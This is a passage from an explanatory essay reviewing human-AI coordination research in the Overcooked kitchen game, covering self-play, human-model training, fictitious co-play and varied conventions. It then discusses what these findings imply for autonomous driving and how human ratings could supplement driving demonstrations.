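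*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play suits competitive games better than cooperative ones. In its competitive example, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points but gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In its cooperative example, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 points but gets 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

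Researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and used half of them to train a model that imitates human players. They then trained one agent with that model as its partner and others only with AI partners. Sixty people each played with one of the agents. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two.

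In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the job. People had no fixed direction, so the agents kept bumping into them until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model often adapted to the person's route.

The imitation model behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so Carroll and colleagues considered whether it had helped simply by preparing the agent for a wider range of situations, whether or not it resembled people. They thought this unlikely, partly because training with a population of AI partners hadn't helped, but they accepted that enough variety might recover most of the lost performance.

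In 2021, Strouse and colleagues reported that an agent could learn to cooperate with people without human data. Their method, fictitious co-play, trains a pool of agents by self-play and keeps unskilled copies from earlier in training. It then trains a new agent to cooperate with all of them. People scored higher with this agent than with one trained with a model of human behavior.

However, the pool contains only partners that were learning to maximise the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent ignored this preference and added onions, which made the soup worthless. A pool can include partners that prefer tomato soup, but only if its designers think of them or have seen people play.

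Training with deliberately varied conventions can still help an agent work well with people. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), CoMeDi was the only agent to score higher with people in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner did, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.045).

The Overcooked studies disagree less than they seem to, because varied partners can prepare an agent for many conventions, and human data shows which ones people use. Gigaflow's random drivers provide similar variety in traffic. But a cook can watch a partner for minutes before settling on a routine, while two drivers at a crossroads have a second or two to settle who goes first. A car prepared for either priority rule has to wait until the other driver's intention is clear, and if both cars wait, neither moves. Learning conventions from people should therefore help more in driving than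 in Overcooked. A driving simulator with people controlling the other cars could test this safely, but neither Cusumano-Towner and colleagues nor Cornelisse and colleagues used one.

### What ratings could add to demonstrations

A demonstration shows what one driver did, but not how good the alternatives were. If the driver waited at a junction, the recording doesn't show whether going first would have been dangerous, slightly rude or just as good. Demonstrations can also be wrong. Five human drivers passed the stopped school bus in Austin along with the Waymo car. A policy that imitated them would learn to do the same, whereas a person rating the clips could give all six vehicles low ratings.

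Chang and colleagues cite two ways to add such judgements to a model that has already learned from recordings. In 2024, Cao and colleagues used human feedback to adjust the model. In 2025, Tian and Goel inferred preferences from the recordings themselves, which avoids the cost of annotators but can't correct a mistake that most of the recorded drivers make.

Ratings are slow to collect. Labellers in the racing game that Kazantzidis and colleagues studied took 7.9 seconds per answer, which yields about 230 answers in half an hour. Half an hour of driving yields 18,000 recorded steps, though most are nearly identical. Raters may also disagree most about conventions, since the racing game's labellers disagreed far more often when no danger was involved. Ratings are therefore most useful for situations that the recordings lack or in which the recorded drivers behaved badly, and questions of courtesy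 need several raters per clip.
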